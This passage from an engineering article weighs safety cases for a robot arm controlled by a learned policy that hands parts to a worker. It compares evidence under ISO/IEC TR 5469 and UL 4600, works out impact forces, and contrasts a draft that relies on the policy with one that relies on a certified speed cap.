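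The vehicle existed only in software. Imrie and colleagues assumed that the simulator captured its dynamics perfectly, so the example does not test the third premise. They plan to repeat it with a physical robot. They also mention a 2024 safety case for a learned controller on a small physical car, but its developers applied only three of the AMLAS stages, and did so after the controller had been built.

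### What the standards ask of machine learning

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an international technical report on AI in safety functions, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It includes an example scheme that sorts AI by how the system uses it and how well engineers can assure it. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has the same text.

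Each use of AI is assigned a level from A to D. A policy that itself keeps the contact force down would be at level A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety-related system. The policy is at level D if a separate monitor protects the worker and the policy cannot affect that monitor. Level C is for AI that is outside the safety function but still affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often the protection has to act. The handover policy would probably be at level C if the engineers argued that the arm is safe partly because the policy rarely triggers the monitor.

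The scheme divides technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as further testing, and for Class III nobody knew of a sufficient set of methods when the report came out. Deep neural networks are likely to be in Class II or III. The class makes no difference at level D, because the existing standards apply to the protection. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows the AI to keep learning during use.

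For reinforcement learning, TR 5469 notes that engineers may struggle to define the correct output for every test. It suggests comparing the policy with a well-tested alternative, or changing the design so that the hazard no longer depends on the policy. A certified speed cap is one such design change.

Engineers who use simulation results as evidence must also validate the simulator. They have to show that it suits the purpose of the test, can reveal the faults that matter, solves its equations correctly and reproduces real measurements.

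KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a comment on a 2022 draft, objects that the classification's usage levels ignore the risk of the machine as a whole. A learned force limit would be at level A1 whether the arm was padded and weighed 1 kg or could break a rib. KAN also points out that the classes depend only on whether safety standards cover the technology, although part of the problem is that the standards don't cover AI. Commenting on the published report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical uses.

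ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 with firmer content, is in preparation. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, as described on DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence*. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 will give guidance, and a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that Part 3, on examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Until the series is complete, TR 5469 remains the main international guidance.

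*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) is a mailing-list message from the head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. He expects that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he took the risk. He adds that a manufacturer may one day have to explain why it did not use AI that would have prevented an accident.

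UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address, such as maintenance, the supply chain and developers' tools. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, the newest in the catalogue. The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* explains that the standard sets no pass mark for safety, and UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The lists are mainly about road vehicles, so an integrator could use the standard for the handover arm only as a checklist.

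The most useful addition for the arm is the *safety performance indicator*, a measurement taken during operation that shows whether an assumption in the safety case is still true. According to UL, the 2023 edition defines these indicators more precisely and adds requirements on how a product behaves after an incident.

A certificate for a company's development process is weaker evidence than a safety case for a particular machine. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, certified the management processes of a research centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. The certificate gives some reason to trust the centre's records, but an assessor would still need test results for each network that controls a car.

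### Which evidence survives a change

The sixth premise is that the claim still holds after the robot, the task or the policy changes. Engineers can make this easier to check by recording in the assurance case, beside each piece of evidence, the gripper, bench layout and software version it depends on.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New gripper | Volunteer studies; reliability calculation for the speed monitor | Effective mass, stopping distance, edges, grip and contact measurements; tests of the policy |
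| Moved workstation | Volunteer studies; reliability calculation; stopping tests | List of places where the arm could trap someone, with measurements there; tests of the policy if the cameras see a different scene |
| Retrained policy | Volunteer studies; reliability calculation; contact measurements, if they cover everything the speed and position limits allow | All tests of the policy |

Suppose the factory fits a gripper that adds 2 kg to the payload. The arm's effective mass rises from 10 to 12 kg, and at 0.16 m/s the greatest impact force on a trapped hand becomes

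$$0.16\times\sqrt{75{,}000\times12}\approx152\ \text{N}$$

This exceeds the 140 N limit, although the monitor still works as its certificate describes. The integrator would have to lower the cap to just under 0.15 m/s and repeat the measurements.

Moving the workstation can change which part of the body the arm reaches, though it doesn't change the arm's mass. If the factory raises the bench by 30 cm, the gripper may pass in front of a shorter worker's face, where the speed limit for a trapped body part is 0.08 m/s. A shelf behind the worker matters less if the speed cap already assumes that the body cannot recoil.

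Retraining is the hardest change to contain, because one network controls everything the policy does. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others, and that engineers cannot test each influence separately. If they retrain the arm to drop fewer parts, they must also retest its contact force. Testing the new policy on records from the old one, within a lifetime error budget, can show that the new policy still meets its cost budget, but such a test cannot support a claim about rare injuries.

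Evidence can also go out of date even if the policy hasn't changed. TR 5469 gives the example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which shifts the data a network receives. It also describes a model that estimates the safe distance to an operator. If somebody speeds up the machine, the model may receive the same input as before and give an answer that is now wrong. The maintenance department therefore needs to know which spare parts and settings the safety case depends on.

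### What the factory can learn from operation

Serious injuries should be far too rare to reveal a problem early, but the speed monitor may stop the arm often enough to reveal one. Suppose that, based on tests before deployment, the engineers expect 0.6 stops an hour, or about five in an eight-hour shift. If the stops are independent, twelve or more would occur by chance in only about one shift in 250. Such a count is a good reason to inspect the arm that day.

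A shift with no stops would be almost as unusual, occurring about once in 120 shifts. It could mean that the policy has improved or that the monitor has stopped responding. The engineers should therefore investigate unexpectedly low counts as well as high ones, and test the monitor periodically.

For a learned policy, a record of the final moment is often not enough. Imrie and colleagues point out that the log of erroneous behaviour has to cover a sequence of states, because the mistake may come well before the collision. If the arm pins a worker's finger against a parts tray, investigators need to see how the hand and the gripper got there.

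TR 5469 recommends adding reported incidents to the test scenarios. After the pinned finger, engineers should simulate a new scenario and take a new contact measurement at the tray, and the integrator should check every other cell with the same tray. One pinned finger in 100,000 handovers might be consistent with the claimed rate, but if the safety case includes the claim that the tray cannot trap a finger, that claim is false. The factory should stop using the arm at that tray until someone has corrected the argument.

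These records depend on people reporting what happened. A worker who sees an occasional bruise as part of the job may never mention it, so the safety officer should ask directly about marks and soreness.

### Two draft cases for the handover arm

The main claim in both drafts is that contact with the arm will cause an injury worse than a bruise less than once in a million hours. The claim applies to one trained adult at a fixed bench, taking 60 parts an hour from an arm that stays below head height.

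In the draft below, the policy carries the claim because it has learned not to press too hard.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The cost counts every contact that could cause such an injury | Hazard list and cost function | A cost for cuts at low force and for dropped parts |
| A force of up to 140 N on the hand does no worse than bruise | Volunteer studies | Injury data for the chest and face, and for repeated contact |
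| The real arm exceeds 140 N no more often than the simulated one | Comparison with a measuring instrument | A validated model of how workers move and react |
| Contacts above 140 N are rare enough | 300 clean real handovers | About 3 million hours of real operation |
| The policy will go on behaving this way | A frozen, identified software version | Evidence that later versions are no worse |

Three hundred clean handovers show only that hard contacts happen fewer than 0.6 times an hour, and that limit is 600,000 times the rate in the main claim. The engineers could argue that few hard contacts cause serious injury, but they would need evidence for that too.

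In the draft below, a certified speed cap carries the claim, together with a force limit for sustained contact.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stays at or below 0.16 m/s near the worker and cannot squeeze with more than 140 N | Circuit analysis and tests of the reaction time | Tests of the force limit against a trapped hand, and of stopping with worn brakes |
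| An impact at 0.16 m/s stays within 140 N | Spring model and contact measurements | Proof that the measurements include the worst posture |
| A force of up to 140 N does no worse than bruise | Volunteer studies | Injury data for the chest and for repeated contact |
| Sharp edges and dropped parts cannot injure the worker | Covered edges and a gripper that stays closed without power | A reliability figure for the interlock that releases the part |
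| A trapped worker can get free | A manual release | Trials with people of different strength |

If the speed monitor and the force limit each fail dangerously $2.5\times10^{-7}$ times an hour, together they use half the allowance in the main claim. The other half has to cover the interlock and anything else the worker's safety depends on.

This draft also has weak points that an assessor should test. The threshold drops to 0.06 m/s once the engineers subtract the 0.1 m/s that the arm can gain while the monitor reacts. If the arm is nearly straight and its effective mass is 20 kg, an impact at 0.16 m/s would reach 196 N instead of 139 N. The same speed produces 80 N against a trapped chest, which is within the standard's limit but above the 60 N that Behrens and colleagues proposed for the chest muscle.

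The engineers can close most gaps in the speed-cap draft with a few weeks of measurements and some mechanical changes, and retraining the policy reopens few of them. They cannot close the policy draft's testing gap before the arm enters service. Both drafts lack the same evidence about injury.

### The objection from confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want to put the machine into use. They start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for support, so they may choose favourable tests and interpret unclear results in its favour. A tidy argument can also persuade an assessor who would have been more cautious with the raw data.

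The vehicle example shows how easily this can happen. The developers treated 60.2 per cent as meeting a 60 per cent requirement and compared an average with a limit that applies to each mission. The published formulas for the probabilistic model also swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal, so as written they require at least 60 per cent of missions to end in a collision. The reported results suggest that Imrie and colleagues calculated the intended quantities, but a reader who expects the formulas to be right could easily miss the mistake.

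Defenders of safety cases can reply that the bias exists with or without a written argument, and that a written argument gives other people specific claims to challenge. The engineers can set the tests and pass marks before they see any results, and give the assessor a list of unresolved doubts. AMLAS-RL adds a separate verification team, which found the vehicle's problem near the obstacle.

That separation has limits. Once the developers return to stage 3, they know about the trials near the obstacle, so the verification team needs new tests for the next version. The two teams also share the same requirements and, in the example, the same simulator, so neither would notice a wrong force limit or a missing delay. Someone outside both teams has to question the requirements and the simulator.

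The reply is therefore strongest when an independent assessor can reject the case. Most manufacturers of robot arms in the European Union assess conformity themselves, but they can still hire an outside engineer to look for ways to defeat the case, with the authority to delay the launch.
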